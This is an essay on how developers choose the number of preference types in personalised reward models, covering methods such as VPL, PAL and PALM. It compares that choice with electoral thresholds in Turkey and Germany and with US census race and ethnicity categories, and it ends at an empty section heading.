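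Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, show how much the measure can matter. They analysed about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two language models' answers. The usual leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes. That ranking gave the winning model a probability of 70% or more in only 10.3% of the votes.

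Moondra and colleagues measured coverage instead of average error. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them predicts it to within a chosen margin. At the same margin, the single global ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five covered more than 96%. A developer who looked at coverage would have a strong reason to use several rankings.

The 96% probably overstates how well five rankings would serve real people, because each vote counts towards whichever ranking turns out to fit it best. Two confident rankings in exactly opposite orders would cover every vote that had a winner, but wouldn't show which one to use for the next visitor. The actual rankings are more informative because they come from votes grouped by features such as language, which a website can often detect in advance. Rankings fitted to one language predicted the votes in that language much more sharply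 than the global ranking did. Arena's data also don't identify voters, so the researchers treated each vote as a separate user.

A developer can still reject some values of K, the number of preference types, without making an ethical judgment. If one K is less accurate than another for every group, it is worse no matter how the groups' accuracies are averaged.

### Whether every technical setting becomes normative

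The argument may seem too broad. Learning rates and random seeds also affect a trained model, and if choosing them is normative too, calling the choice of K normative doesn't distinguish it from those choices.

The second premise limits which choices the argument covers. If each group would be served about equally well under several learning rates, choosing among them requires no judgement about what anyone is owed. But if one rate served the majority slightly better and a minority much worse, choosing it would raise the same question as choosing K. Polis's rule of leaving out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes is a technical setting that also raises this question, since it could exclude a group whose members tend to vote only a few times.

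Random seeds are a harder case. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of language models that suit users with different priorities. In one experiment they built a set of three models three times, changing only the training seed. The loss to the worst-served combination of priorities ranged from 11.7% to 19.2%. Adding a fourth model reduced the average of that loss only from 14.2% to 10.7%, so changing the seed could affect the loss more than adding a model.

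Training once with an arbitrary seed is in effect drawing lots, which can be a fair way to choose when nobody knows whom the draw will favour. But if a developer tries three seeds, sees how each group fares and then picks one, they are choosing between groups and owe those groups a reason. Choosing the number of types, K, is rarely like a lottery because its effects are easier to foresee. When K is lower, small groups are the most likely to lose their own type.

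### Whether the aggregation rule carries all the ethical weight

With groups A, B and C, population weighting produced the same result with two types as with three, while the other rules produced different results. Someone might conclude that the ethical choice is the choice of rule, and that K matters only when the developer has chosen a bad rule.

Under population weighting, the number of preference types, K, does not affect a single decision based on an exact count of approvals. In reward models, K can matter even under population weighting, because of uneven participation or the use of reward scores. K also matters under the worst-off rule, because a group can count as worst off only if it has its own type. A developer who adopts this rule to protect minorities and then sets K to 2 may protect none of the minorities the rule was meant for.

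A system that routes each user to the model for their own type doesn't combine the types' preferences into one decision, so it may have no aggregation rule for weighting them. How the system treats the plain-language readers then depends on whether some type fits them, and therefore largely on K, the number of types.

### Models without fixed types

If sorting people into a fixed number of types causes the problem, a developer could try not to sort them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace types with a continuous description of each user. Their method, VPL, uses two networks. An encoder reads a few comparisons made by one user and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the user's preferences. A reward model then scores each response given z, so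 the same response can get different scores for users with different z.

Training maximises

average of log P(user's picks | z) − β × KL(q(z), p(z))

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution for the user, and p(z) is the prior shared by all users. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(z) departs from p(z). The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the KL term penalises the model for treating a user as unusual.

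Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language data with simulated users who cared about different qualities of an answer. With two kinds of user, one favouring helpfulness and the other honesty, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly and a single reward model 49.8%. With four kinds, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. In the first test, the values of z formed clusters that matched the two kinds of user even though the number of kinds was not specified in advance, which is an advantage over a mixture model. But both tests used a few built-in types, so they provide little evidence of how well VPL would represent people whose preferences vary smoothly.

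The designer of a VPL model still sets the length of z and the strength of the prior, β. The length limits how many independent ways users can differ. It was 512 in the smaller language model, which is hardly a limit, but 8, 16 or 32 in the robot experiments.

The strength of the prior matters more. In a simple linear version of the method, suppose a user's choices indicate a preference for plain words of strength 2, the average user's preference is 0, and the prior counts for as much as 10β comparisons. After ten comparisons, the estimate is 2 × 10/(10 + 10β), which is 2 when β = 0, 1 when β = 1, and 0.2 when β = 9. With a very large β, the method would treat everyone alike, as a model with K = 1 does. In the full model, the reward network can partly compensate by responding more strongly to small differences in z. Poddar and colleagues set β to zero in the helpfulness and honesty tests,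 which removes the pull towards the average. That suits simulated users who answer consistently, but some pull might better serve real users who have made only a few careless choices.

Part of the original choice therefore returns in a milder form. With VPL, the designer decides how much evidence it takes to move the estimate of a person's preferences away from the average, and there is no step at which a group suddenly gains or loses its own reward function. A small group can still lose out, because the encoder learns from the training data which differences to detect, and it may never learn to detect a preference that few people in the data share.

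In PAL, K itself survives under another name. Chen and colleagues criticise methods in which the designer decides "the number and axes" of the preferences to model. In one version of PAL, each user has an ideal point in a learned space, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. To save data, the model builds every user's ideal point, a, from K shared prototypes:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

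Each user has their own weights, which cannot be negative and sum to one. A new user needs to provide only enough comparisons to estimate K weights. Someone must still choose the number of prototypes, and Chen and colleagues propose doing so by cross-validation, which measures accuracy on held-out data.

This K is less restrictive than the number of types in a mixture, because people can lie anywhere between the prototypes, though not outside them. Suppose a map's horizontal axis runs from brief to detailed and its vertical axis measures a liking for plain words. With prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the model can represent any taste in length but no taste in wording. It moves a plain-language reader from (0, 1) to (0, 0), treating them as someone who wants answers of medium length and doesn't mind idioms. A third prototype at (0, 1) would fix this, so the choice between two and three matters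 to the readers here much as it did before.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prototypes won't generalise to new users who fall outside them, and suggest adding prototypes over time as future work. In their best result with new users, PAL with K = 2 predicted 91.6% of choices between summaries after ten comparisons from each user. This result doesn't test the problem, because those users differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries, and two prototypes can span that difference completely.

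A developer could also give every user a separate model, as Gârbacea recommends, but that still takes a position on the question, because it sets K to the number of users. Gârbacea accepts that full personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles or help a system manipulate them, and proposes to limit it with safety rules that apply to everyone, which somebody has to set. Poddar and colleagues face the same problem when they ask when a model should set a user's values aside for more universal ones. One of their suggestions is to let the system's designer list topics on which the model should not adapt.

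Removing types also makes some decisions harder. If a developer has to train one policy for everybody and applies the worst-off rule to individuals, the most dissatisfied person determines the result. The obvious remedy would be to group people again, but the developer would then have to choose the number of groups.

### Reasons for few types and reasons for many

Halpern and colleagues, who proposed pairwise calibration, keep K, the size of their ensembles, small partly for an explicitly normative reason. They want to limit the risks of extreme personalisation, which they say could reinforce biases, promote echo chambers and worsen polarisation. Their experiments measure calibration, so they don't test whether this happens. The number of types is also a poor guide to the danger, because two types that matched two political camps could isolate people more than twenty types that differed in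 tone and level of detail.

Cost is a more straightforward reason to limit the number of policies. Kim and colleagues note that a provider has to train, store and serve each additional policy, and that checking it by human review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) is also expensive. Having fewer policies to check benefits small groups too. If a safety team can test five policies thoroughly or fifty superficially, a group with its own policy among the fifty may get answers that fit its tastes better, but from a policy that has been tested less.

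Small types can also threaten privacy. A reward function fitted to six people is close to a summary of their choices, and anyone who can query it may be able to work out their tastes. The system's behavior can also reveal how it has classed a user. If an assistant switches to plain wording for one employee, a colleague looking at the screen might guess that the system has classed that person as a second-language reader. Merging the group with a larger one hides its members but serves them less well, and some of them might prefer to be identified.

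The main reason to use more types is that people with unusual preferences otherwise get a system built for someone else. Gârbacea points out that the disadvantage compounds when a person is in the minority on several matters. Suppose 70% of people share the majority preference on each of three independent matters, such as formality, detail and style. A model that follows the majority on each matter then completely suits only 0.7³, or 34%, of people, while 2.7% are in the minority on all three.

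More types also reduce the distortion within each type, which arises because a type's reward function averages its members' preferences, just as a single reward function averages everyone's. But removing this distortion entirely soon becomes impractical, since giving every combination of yes-or-no preferences its own type takes eight types for three preferences and 1,024 for ten. This favours methods such as VPL and PAL, which describe a person by several numbers instead of one label.

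One argument for more types is that personalisation is what Gârbacea calls a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That may hold when data are plentiful, but with a fixed set of comparisons, every new type leaves fewer comparisons for the others. In their dialogue test, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a method which raised the minority's score lowered the majority's.

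How these reasons balance depends on the subject. If the developer can afford many types and protect privacy, the case for them is strong for tone and reading level, where matching people's preferences doesn't create echo chambers. The case is weaker for political questions, because giving each camp a separate model might expose its members only to what they already believe.

### How much a few policies can cover

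Recent work on portfolios, small sets of models chosen so that most users have one that suits them, quantifies this trade-off. Kim and colleagues start with a fixed list of reward functions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and describe each user by the weights they give these functions. Their algorithm, PALM, creates a grid of possible weightings and trains a policy for the one that might be worst served so far. It then uses mathematical bounds to find which other weightings that policy serves well enough. It repeats these steps until the whole grid is covered, then removes redundant policies. In the largest test, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies in each run and kept five.

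That test used prompts from the HelpSteer dataset. Its four reward functions were four of the 19 scores that the reward model ArmoRM gives each response. The gap in the table is the percentage by which the best policy in the set falls short of one trained specifically for a given weighting. The researchers set the scores so that the untrained model averages about zero, so the gap is roughly the share of the possible improvement that a user misses.

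| Policies in the set | Average gap | Worst gap | Worst gap with evenly spaced weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 6.8% | 14.6% |

A few policies can capture most of the possible improvement, especially when the developer chooses them well. With two policies, PALM's worst gap is little more than a third of the worst gap from evenly spaced weightings. With three, the average user misses less than 3% of the possible improvement, so a developer might reasonably stop there, but the worst-served weighting still misses 14%. Whether to add a fourth and a fifth depends on how much the worst-served users' loss should count, which a developer can't determine from the table.

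The average also depends on who the users are. Kim and colleagues calculated it from 50 randomly drawn weightings, not from real people. If many actual users had priorities close to the worst-served weighting, their average loss would be much larger than the average in the table.

PALM's guarantee covers every weighting of the listed reward functions, but no other preferences. If those functions measure coherence and safety but not plain wording, no weighting describes readers who want plain wording, and adding policies won't help them. The theorem's upper limit on the number of policies is also loose. With four reward functions and settings that allow a multiplicative error of up to 60%, it can exceed 400,000, so the evidence that five policies are enough comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

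Moondra and colleagues make the choice of who is left out more explicit. Their method links three quantities: the error a user may face, the share of users who must have a model within that error, and the number of models. Fixing any two determines the best achievable value of the third. A simple version of their algorithm keeps adding whichever model covers the most users not yet covered, and stops when it reaches the required share.

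Suppose this algorithm had one suitable model for each group among the original 100 annotators. It would first add the model for the 55 who like detail, then the one for the 37 who like brevity. If the developer required 90% coverage, the algorithm would stop there, at 92%, and the eight who like plain language would have no suitable model. If the developer required 95%, it would add the third model. The developer doesn't choose K directly in this method, but must decide what share of people may be left without a suitable model.

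The people left uncovered may have traits in common. Moondra and colleagues also applied their method to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, and found that young defendants and those with few previous offences were among the hardest to cover with a small set of models. They take this as a reason to develop better models, since adding more of the existing ones can't help defendants whose outcomes none of them predicts well.

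## The comparison with electoral thresholds and numbers of seats

Countries that use proportional representation also have to decide how small a party can be and still win seats. Many have a legal threshold, a fixed share of the vote below which a party gets no seats. The number of seats creates another limit, because a party can't win a fraction of a seat. A selection criterion such as BIC works like a legal threshold, although nobody enacted it. K, the number of preference types, is closer to the number of seats.

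### How the number of seats limits small groups

If n voters fill k seats, the Hare quota is n/k votes, an equal share of the voters for each seat. The Droop quota is the smallest whole number above n/(k + 1), which is the smallest number of votes that at most k candidates can reach. With 100 voters and five seats, the Droop quota is 17, because six candidates with 17 votes each would need 102 votes.

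| Seats (k) | Hare quota | Droop quota | Voters needed out of 100 (Hare) | Voters needed out of 100 (Droop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | just over 25% | 34 | 26 |
| 5 | 20% | just over 16.7% | 20 | 17 |
| 12 | 8.3% | just over 7.7% | 9 | 8 |
| 13 | 7.7% | just over 7.1% | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 2% | just over 1.96% | 2 | 2 |

A group of 2% fills a Hare quota only when there are at least 50 seats. It also needs at least 50 seats to fill a Droop quota, because with 49 seats that quota is just over 2%.

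Whether the legal threshold or the number of seats is the higher barrier depends on the country. Germany's national parliament, the Bundestag, has 630 seats, so its Hare quota is 0.16% of the vote, but the law normally requires 5%. Turkey elects 600 members from 87 districts (International IDEA, *Electoral system for national legislature*), an average of about seven per district. In a seven-seat district, a party needs just over 12.5% of the vote to be sure of a seat. A party can therefore pass Turkey's national threshold, now 7%, and still win few seats or none. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, make this point in their *Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* (2022).

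Unlike a large party, which can win many seats, a large group of people who agree needs only one type. Suppose the original 100 annotators, divided 55, 37 and eight, were voters filling five seats. If each group got a seat for every full Hare quota and the leftover seats went to the largest remainders, the groups would get three seats, two seats and none. With K = 5, though, the 55 people who like detail would not need three identical types, so the eight plain-language readers could have one of their own.

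The quota therefore gives the number of types that guarantees a group a place even in the worst case, when everyone else is also divided into groups. With 12 types, the group of eight readers must be among the 12 largest, because 12 other groups of eight would need 96 people and only 92 remain. With 11 types, 11 other groups of eight or nine could rank ahead of it. In the actual example, three types are enough.

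### What a group of size n/k can claim

Researchers in social choice have turned the quota into a guarantee that doesn't depend on parties. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies one such guarantee, justified representation, to the choice of which k online comments to highlight for n users. A selection satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k users who all approve of some comment in common, at least one user approves of a selected comment.

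In their example, a platform chooses three comments for six users, who are split into a red and a blue camp. If it picks the three with the broadest approval across both camps, four users approve of none of them. Two of these are reds who agree on a comment, and the other two are blues who agree on a comment. Justified representation gives each pair a claim to representation, because with three comments for six users, any two who approve of the same comment have one. When Revel and colleagues added this requirement to real discussions of campus protests, more users had a comment they approved of, with no loss on other measures of conversational quality.

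The definition also applies to preference types if we replace comments with candidate reward functions. Say that an annotator approves of a reward function if it predicts at least 75% of their choices. With 100 annotators and K = 3, any 34 people who approve of the same reward function have a claim to representation. The eight plain-language readers have no claim until K reaches 13.

A simple procedure always meets this guarantee. The developer picks the reward function that the most annotators approve of, sets those annotators aside, and repeats with the rest. As long as a cohesive group of n/K people remains, each pick removes at least n/K people, so no such group can remain after K picks. The algorithm of Moondra and colleagues works the same way, except that it stops once it has covered a required share of users, rather than after K picks. With the original annotators and K = 3, the eight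 plain-language readers get the third type, which is more than the guarantee requires.

The guarantee is also weak because it requires only one satisfied member per group. A group of 34 could meet it even if no selected reward function predicted the other 33 members' choices well. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement looks minimal but note that common algorithms for meeting it don't produce such perverse results.

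Proportionally fair clustering applies the same idea to distances. Each annotator is a point on a map of tastes, and each type is a centre. The clustering is proportionally fair if there is no group of at least n/k annotators for whom another possible centre would be closer to every member than that member's current centre. Ordinary clustering may not satisfy this condition, because it minimises a total over all annotators without a guarantee for any group.

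Suppose K = 3 and the map holds two camps of 45 people, two units apart. Two groups of five lie 10 units to either side of the midpoint between the camps, at right angles to the line joining them. K-means minimises the total squared distance from people to their centres. Merging the camps puts 90 people one unit from their centre, for a total of 90. The best alternative merges one camp with a group of five, for a total of about 455. K-means therefore gives each group of five its own type and makes the two camps share one. This result isn't proportionally fair, because each camp has more than n/K = 33.3 people and all 45 of its members would be closer to a centre of their own.

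A guarantee based on size favors the larger camps, while K-means favors the small groups because their tastes are further from everyone else's. Mixture models fitted by likelihood can behave like K-means, since the gain from adding a type depends on how distinctive a group is as well as how large it is. It isn't obvious which is fairer. The guarantee gives every person an equal claim, but it doesn't distinguish between slightly misrepresenting 45 people and giving five people something quite unlike what they want.

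Sometimes no choice of centres is proportionally fair. Take six annotators in two distant groups of three, with K = 3, so that any two people have a claim. One group has at most one type. Suppose its members' tastes run in a circle:

| Annotator | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Distance to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the group's only type is X, the second and third annotators would both be closer to Z. If it is Z, the first and second would both be closer to Y. If it is Y, the first and third would both be closer to X. A developer can still aim for a weaker version, which counts an objection only if everyone making it would be much closer to the alternative.

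### Turkey's 10% threshold

From 1983, a Turkish party needed more than 10% of the national vote to win any seats in parliament. In the November 2002 election, Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak stood in the province of Şırnak for DEHAP, a party with a pro-Kurdish following. DEHAP won 45.95% of the vote there but only 6.22% nationally, so neither man was elected. The AKP, which formed the next government, took two of the province's three seats with 14.05%, and an independent took the third with 9.69%.

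The national threshold kept DEHAP out, not the number of seats. Turkey uses the D'Hondt method, which divides each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. Without the threshold, DEHAP's votes would have won at least two of the three seats.

A group of annotators can be in the same position. Speakers of a regional language might supply 46% of the comparisons on questions about their region but only 6% of the whole dataset. Fitting one set of types to all the data could merge them into a larger group's type, while fitting separate types for each subject might show that they are the largest group on questions about their region.

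Only two of the 18 parties passed the threshold nationally in 2002. The AKP won 66% of the seats with 34.26% of the vote. About 14.5 million votes, or 45.3%, went to candidates who won no seats. The next table shows how much of that loss a lower threshold would have prevented if everyone had still voted as they did.

| National threshold | Further parties above it | Share of votes without representation |
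|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 45.3% |
| 7% | DYP (9.54%), MHP (8.36%), GP (7.25%) | about 20% |
| 5% | also DEHAP (6.22%) and ANAP (5.13%) | about 9% |

Yumak and Sadak complained that Turkey's 10% threshold interfered with the people's free choice of their legislature. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by 13 votes to four in *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008). The majority accepted that the threshold had the legitimate aim of avoiding a badly fragmented parliament and so strengthening the government. They also said that a 10% threshold in general "appears excessive". Turkey's was the highest in Europe, where about 5% was more usual, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had recommended no more than 3% for established democracies.

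The majority based its decision on two considerations. First, the 2002 election followed an economic and political crisis in which voters abandoned the governing parties, so the threshold alone didn't explain the unrepresented votes. Second, small parties had found ways around the threshold. In 1991 some put their candidates on larger parties' lists, and only 0.5% of votes went unrepresented. In 2007 DEHAP's successor ran its candidates as independents, who faced no threshold, and won 20 seats.

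The four dissenting judges replied that parties' evasions can't justify a system that works only when parties evade it. They added that these tactics brought back the small parties the threshold was supposed to keep out. The majority conceded this last point, which makes their reasoning awkward, because they found the threshold tolerable only on account of tactics that defeated its purpose.

The history in the judgment gives only mixed support to the claim that the threshold produced stable government. Without the threshold, Turkey had stable majorities after the 1965 and 1969 elections, then a series of fragile coalitions in the 1970s. With it, single parties won majorities in 1983, 1987, 2002 and 2007, but not in 1991, 1995 or 1999. The ruling itself is also limited support for a high threshold, because the court asked whether Turkey had exceeded the wide discretion that states have over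 electoral systems, and a poor rule can fall within that discretion.

Turkey cut its electoral threshold to 7% in 2022. Al-Monitor's *Turkey revises election law in risky bid to block breakaway conservatives* (2022) reports that many saw the change as an attempt to divide the opposition. The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR welcomed the cut but asked Turkey to consider lowering the threshold further. Turkey has had a presidential system since 2018, so its government no longer depends on a majority in parliament. This weakened the argument that a high threshold keeps government stable, even though parties and voters might be just as divided as before.

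### The German rulings on thresholds

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has examined the same argument more closely. In 2011 it struck down the 5% threshold for electing Germany's members of the European Parliament. The Bundestag replaced it with a 3% threshold, which the court also struck down, by five votes to three (*Three-percent electoral threshold in the law governing European elections unconstitutional*, 2014).

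The court started from the principle that every vote should have the same influence on the composition of the parliament, so any threshold needs a strong reason. At the national level, the reason is that parliament must elect a government and keep supporting it, which requires a stable majority. The European Parliament did not yet have a comparable role, though it might acquire one. The court required reliable evidence that the European Parliament's work would suffer without a threshold, and found only speculation. The judges also rejected the argument that 3% was too low to matter, because about 1% of the German vote was enough for a seat, so a party with 2% would lose seats it had otherwise won.

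Justice Müller dissented, arguing that the court had demanded too much proof. Müller thought judges should ask what would happen if every member state abolished its threshold, and that the legislature could reasonably predict that the resulting fragmentation would obstruct majorities. If the legislature was right, Germany could restore the threshold only for the next election, so the damage would last a full term.

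Müller's test is useful for preference types. Adding one type for eight people has few drawbacks, but a developer who adds it because the group has eight members should be prepared to do the same for every other distinct group of eight. Among 100 annotators there could be 12 such groups. The developer therefore has to judge the effects of the rule, which could be much worse than those of adding one type.

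In 2024 the court considered the Bundestag itself, where the argument from stable government is strongest. It ruled by seven votes to one, in *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), that 5% was a suitable threshold but that the law went further than necessary because it could exclude the CSU, a party that stands only in Bavaria and might fall below 5% nationally. The CSU's members have always sat in a joint parliamentary group with those of its sister party, the CDU, so excluding them would not prevent fragmentation. The court restored an older exception for parties whose candidates won at least three constituencies, to apply until the legislature changed the law.

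In the next election, in February 2025, the new party BSW narrowly missed the threshold. It won 4.981% of the vote and no seats, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that BSW was 9,529 votes short and that, by the party's own account, it should have had 35 seats. In 2021, Die Linke had entered the Bundestag with a smaller share, 4.9%, because it won three constituencies, as the Bundestag notes in its report on the 2025 result.

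BSW's absence also affected who could govern. The CDU, CSU and SPD together won 45.0% of the vote but got 328 of the 630 seats, or 52%, because 13.7% of the vote went to parties that won no seats. If BSW had taken 35 seats and the other parties had shared the rest in the same proportions, the three would have had about 310, six short of a majority. BSW alleged counting errors and sought a recount, but the Constitutional Court rejected its complaint in a decision published in November 2026, because the party had not described any specific error that could have changed the distribution of seats.

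The German court accepted a 5% threshold for one parliament but rejected even 3% for another with the same voters. Whether a threshold such as 5% is fair depends on what the elected body has to do, so its use in parliaments is not a good reason for setting a 5% minimum for preference types.

### Whether a reward model needs anything like stable government

Few reward models face a problem like keeping a government in office. If a developer routes each user to the model for their own type, the preferences of different types never have to be reconciled. Even if one policy must serve everybody, an aggregation rule always produces an answer, however many types there are, so deadlock cannot occur.

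The parallel is closest under the worst-off and product rules, which let a small type block a decision. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Turkey's coalitions in the 1970s were fragile partly because small parties had disproportionate influence over policy. A type with ten members could have similar power over a language model, and a minimum size would prevent that. But this power comes from the rule the developer chose, so the developer could limit it by changing the rule instead of removing the type.

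A developer might also argue that small types make the system work badly, because each reward function needs enough data. In its 2024 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court similarly reasoned that a threshold secures parliamentary groups of a certain minimum size. The need for data is a good reason to require a minimum number of comparisons for each type, but a poor reason to require a minimum share of annotators. Sixteen people who supply 800 comparisons provide the same information about their tastes whether they are 8% of the annotators or 0.8%.

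The cost of training and testing separate policies is a better reason for having few types, but it works more like a limit on the number of seats than like a legal threshold. A budget for five policies limits K to five but does not determine which groups get them. The developer could give them to the five largest groups, or include a small group that the other four policies serve very badly.

The German rulings suggest a test for such reasons, in which the developer would have to name a function that an extra type would impair, show evidence of the impairment, and check whether a milder measure would work. As in the case of the CSU, a milder measure might be enough if the plain-language readers share most of their preferences with a larger group. A method that pools data across groups, such as SharedRep-RLHF, might then serve them well enough, and merging them completely into that group would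 go further than necessary.

How easily the developer can reverse the decision should partly determine whether to demand such evidence or accept a reasonable forecast, as Müller would. A developer who routes users can withdraw a type that performs badly, so there is a strong case for trying the type first. A forecast should count for more if the type would affect a policy that everybody uses and the developer could not replace for a year.

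A third possibility in electoral law is to exempt particular groups from the threshold. In Germany, the SSW, a party that represents national minorities, does not have to reach 5%, and it won one seat in 2025 with 0.2% of the vote. A developer could likewise reserve a type for second-language readers, regardless of the selection criterion. The developer would have to know in advance which groups deserve protection, and any group it did not name would not be protected.

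### Where the comparison breaks down

Voters and parties know the legal threshold before an election and can respond to it. In Turkey, the share of unrepresented votes fell from 19.4% in 1987 to 0.5% in 1991, after small parties joined larger ones' lists. Annotators can't respond because they usually don't know that a threshold exists, and even the developer can't work out its level until the comparisons have been collected.

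It helps that annotators don't know the threshold, because they could otherwise try to manipulate the outcome. A few dozen people might agree to pick every answer with a bulleted list, even if only some of them liked lists, so that the fitted model would include a type that prefers lists. Parties also form joint electoral lists to pass a threshold, but they do so publicly, and voters can judge them for it.

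Parties also name themselves, publish programmes and choose their leaders. A preference type has only the name a developer gives it after looking at its members' choices, and those members may never learn that they belong to it. BSW knew exactly how many votes it was short and could take its case to court, whereas the plain-language readers would not know they had missed a threshold, or even that anyone might count them as a group.

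The most important difference is that a group below the threshold can still influence a reward model. Even without a type of their own, the eight plain-language readers shift the "brief" type slightly towards plain words. By contrast, a vote for BSW affected the make-up of the Bundestag only by leaving more seats for the other parties.

The eight people also add to the weight of the "brief" type. If the developer discarded them, as an election discards votes for parties below the threshold, the "detailed" type would have 55 of the remaining 92 people, or 60%, and the "brief" type would have 40%. With the eight assigned to the "brief" type, the shares are 55% and 45%. Under population weighting, the eight therefore strengthen a type whose reward function mostly reflects other people's preferences.

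This resembles a spare vote, a proposed reform in which voters name a second party to receive their vote if their first choice misses the threshold. The voter chooses that second party, whereas the mixture model assigns annotators to the type that best predicts their past choices, which may not be the one they would prefer. The plain-language readers assigned to the "brief" type might prefer the "detailed" one, whose longer answers explain unfamiliar words.

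A developer could let annotators choose their own type by showing them sample answers from each type's model and asking which model they would rather use. That would correct assignments that people dislike. But with K = 2, the eight annotators who want plain language would still have to choose between a model that favours detail and one that favours brevity.

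## The comparison with survey and census categories

Someone filling in a census form may find that none of the boxes fit, which is the same problem the eight plain-language readers face when K = 2. Statistical agencies have debated for decades how many boxes to offer, and they publish their reasons, so their decisions are easier to examine than those of AI developers.

### How a survey fixes its groups

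A survey's designers shape its groups when they choose which answers to offer, assign number codes to write-in responses, and decide which groups to report. The Census Bureau (2024) explains that its code list also governs how it classifies detailed answers, and so what appears in its tables.

Detail recorded at one of these steps can be lost at the next. The 2020 US census form had no separate box for people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) descent. It listed Lebanese and Egyptian as examples under "White" and provided a space there for a more specific answer, according to *Reporting of Middle Eastern and North African Responses in the 2020 Census*. More than 3.5 million people reported a MENA identity, and the coders recorded which one. The Census Bureau's *Lebanese, Iranian and Egyptian Populations Represented Nearly Half of the MENA Population* (2023) therefore gives separate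 counts for each group. But federal rules classed MENA answers as White, so a table of the main racial groups merged them into a category of about 235 million people.

An agency can't recover detail that its form never collected. The 2020 form also had a new write-in space under "Black or African American", and the Census Bureau (2023) reports that changes like these produced the first counts from the race question for some groups. In earlier censuses, members of those groups could tick a box but had no space to write a more specific answer.

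Preference data pass through similar steps. Annotators first choose among candidate responses, and as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, they can't select a view that none of the responses expresses. The fitting procedure then groups the annotators by their choices, as coders group written survey answers, and K caps the number of groups. To refit the model with a higher K, a developer needs each annotator's choices and not just the type labels, much as an agency needs the written answers to regroup them.

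### The US standard from 1977 to 2024

In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, issued Statistical Policy Directive 15. The directive gave all federal agencies one minimum set of racial and ethnic categories, largely because new civil rights laws required them to monitor discrimination. OMB has revised the categories twice. It describes them as social and political constructs with no biological basis.

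| Version | Minimum categories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | White; Black; Asian or Pacific Islander; American Indian or Alaskan Native. Hispanic origin recorded separately | First common standard |
| 1997 | White; Black or African American; Asian; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; American Indian or Alaska Native. Hispanic or Latino recorded separately | Pacific Islanders separated from Asians; people may choose several races |
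| 2024 | White; Middle Eastern or North African; Black or African American; Hispanic or Latino; Asian; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander; American Indian or Alaska Native | One combined question; MENA separated from White; more detail collected by default |

The 1997 revision shows how a fixed number of categories can narrow a debate. The committee that advised OMB wanted to keep the number "manageable", so it advised against adding categories and recommended leaving Native Hawaiians in "Asian or Pacific Islander". OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data on Race* (1997) records that about 7,000 people sent postcards objecting. Because the committee had advised against new categories, they asked OMB to move Native Hawaiians into the American Indian or Alaska Native category instead of creating a separate one. Tribal governments opposed the move because they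 considered that category's data essential to programmes for American Indians. OMB ultimately created a separate category.

As long as the number of categories seemed fixed, people could argue only about which larger group should absorb Native Hawaiians. Similarly, a developer who treats K, the number of preference types, as given can ask only which type should absorb a group, not whether to add another type.

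### The evidence behind the 2024 revision

By 2020 the separate census questions on race and Hispanic origin were working badly. OMB (2024) reports that 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino in that year's census either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". The Census Bureau had already tested alternatives in its 2015 National Content Test, which used a representative sample of 1.2 million housing units and about 75,000 follow-up interviews. A combined question sharply reduced the use of "Some Other Race" by Hispanic respondents. The Census Bureau (2017) also reported that a design with a separate Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category performed well.

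OMB received over 20,000 public comments on the proposals. Nearly all those that discussed the MENA category supported it. A few objected that some people from the region consider themselves White, or that the government shouldn't collect such data at all.

Other commenters worried that people who are both Black and Latino would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question. In the 2015 test, their numbers did not differ significantly between the two formats. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had selected both identities when recruited. The test is better evidence about national totals, but the interviews suggest those totals may not fully reflect how people see themselves. OMB adopted the combined question and made the issue a priority for further research.

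Some commenters wanted the MENA category to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. When the 2015 test offered a MENA box, 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose it. OMB did not name these groups because so few of their members had placed themselves in the category. A developer who fits a mixture model, by contrast, does not ask annotators which group they belong to.

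The 2024 standard also requires agencies to collect more detail within each main category unless OMB exempts them. For most categories, the form lists six groups and leaves a space for others. In the original proposal, the six MENA groups were the two largest Arab nationalities from the Middle East, the two largest from North Africa, and the two largest non-Arab nationalities. OMB kept the number at six but chose the groups by size alone, so Iraqis replaced Moroccans on the form.

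### Where the standard stands in late 2026

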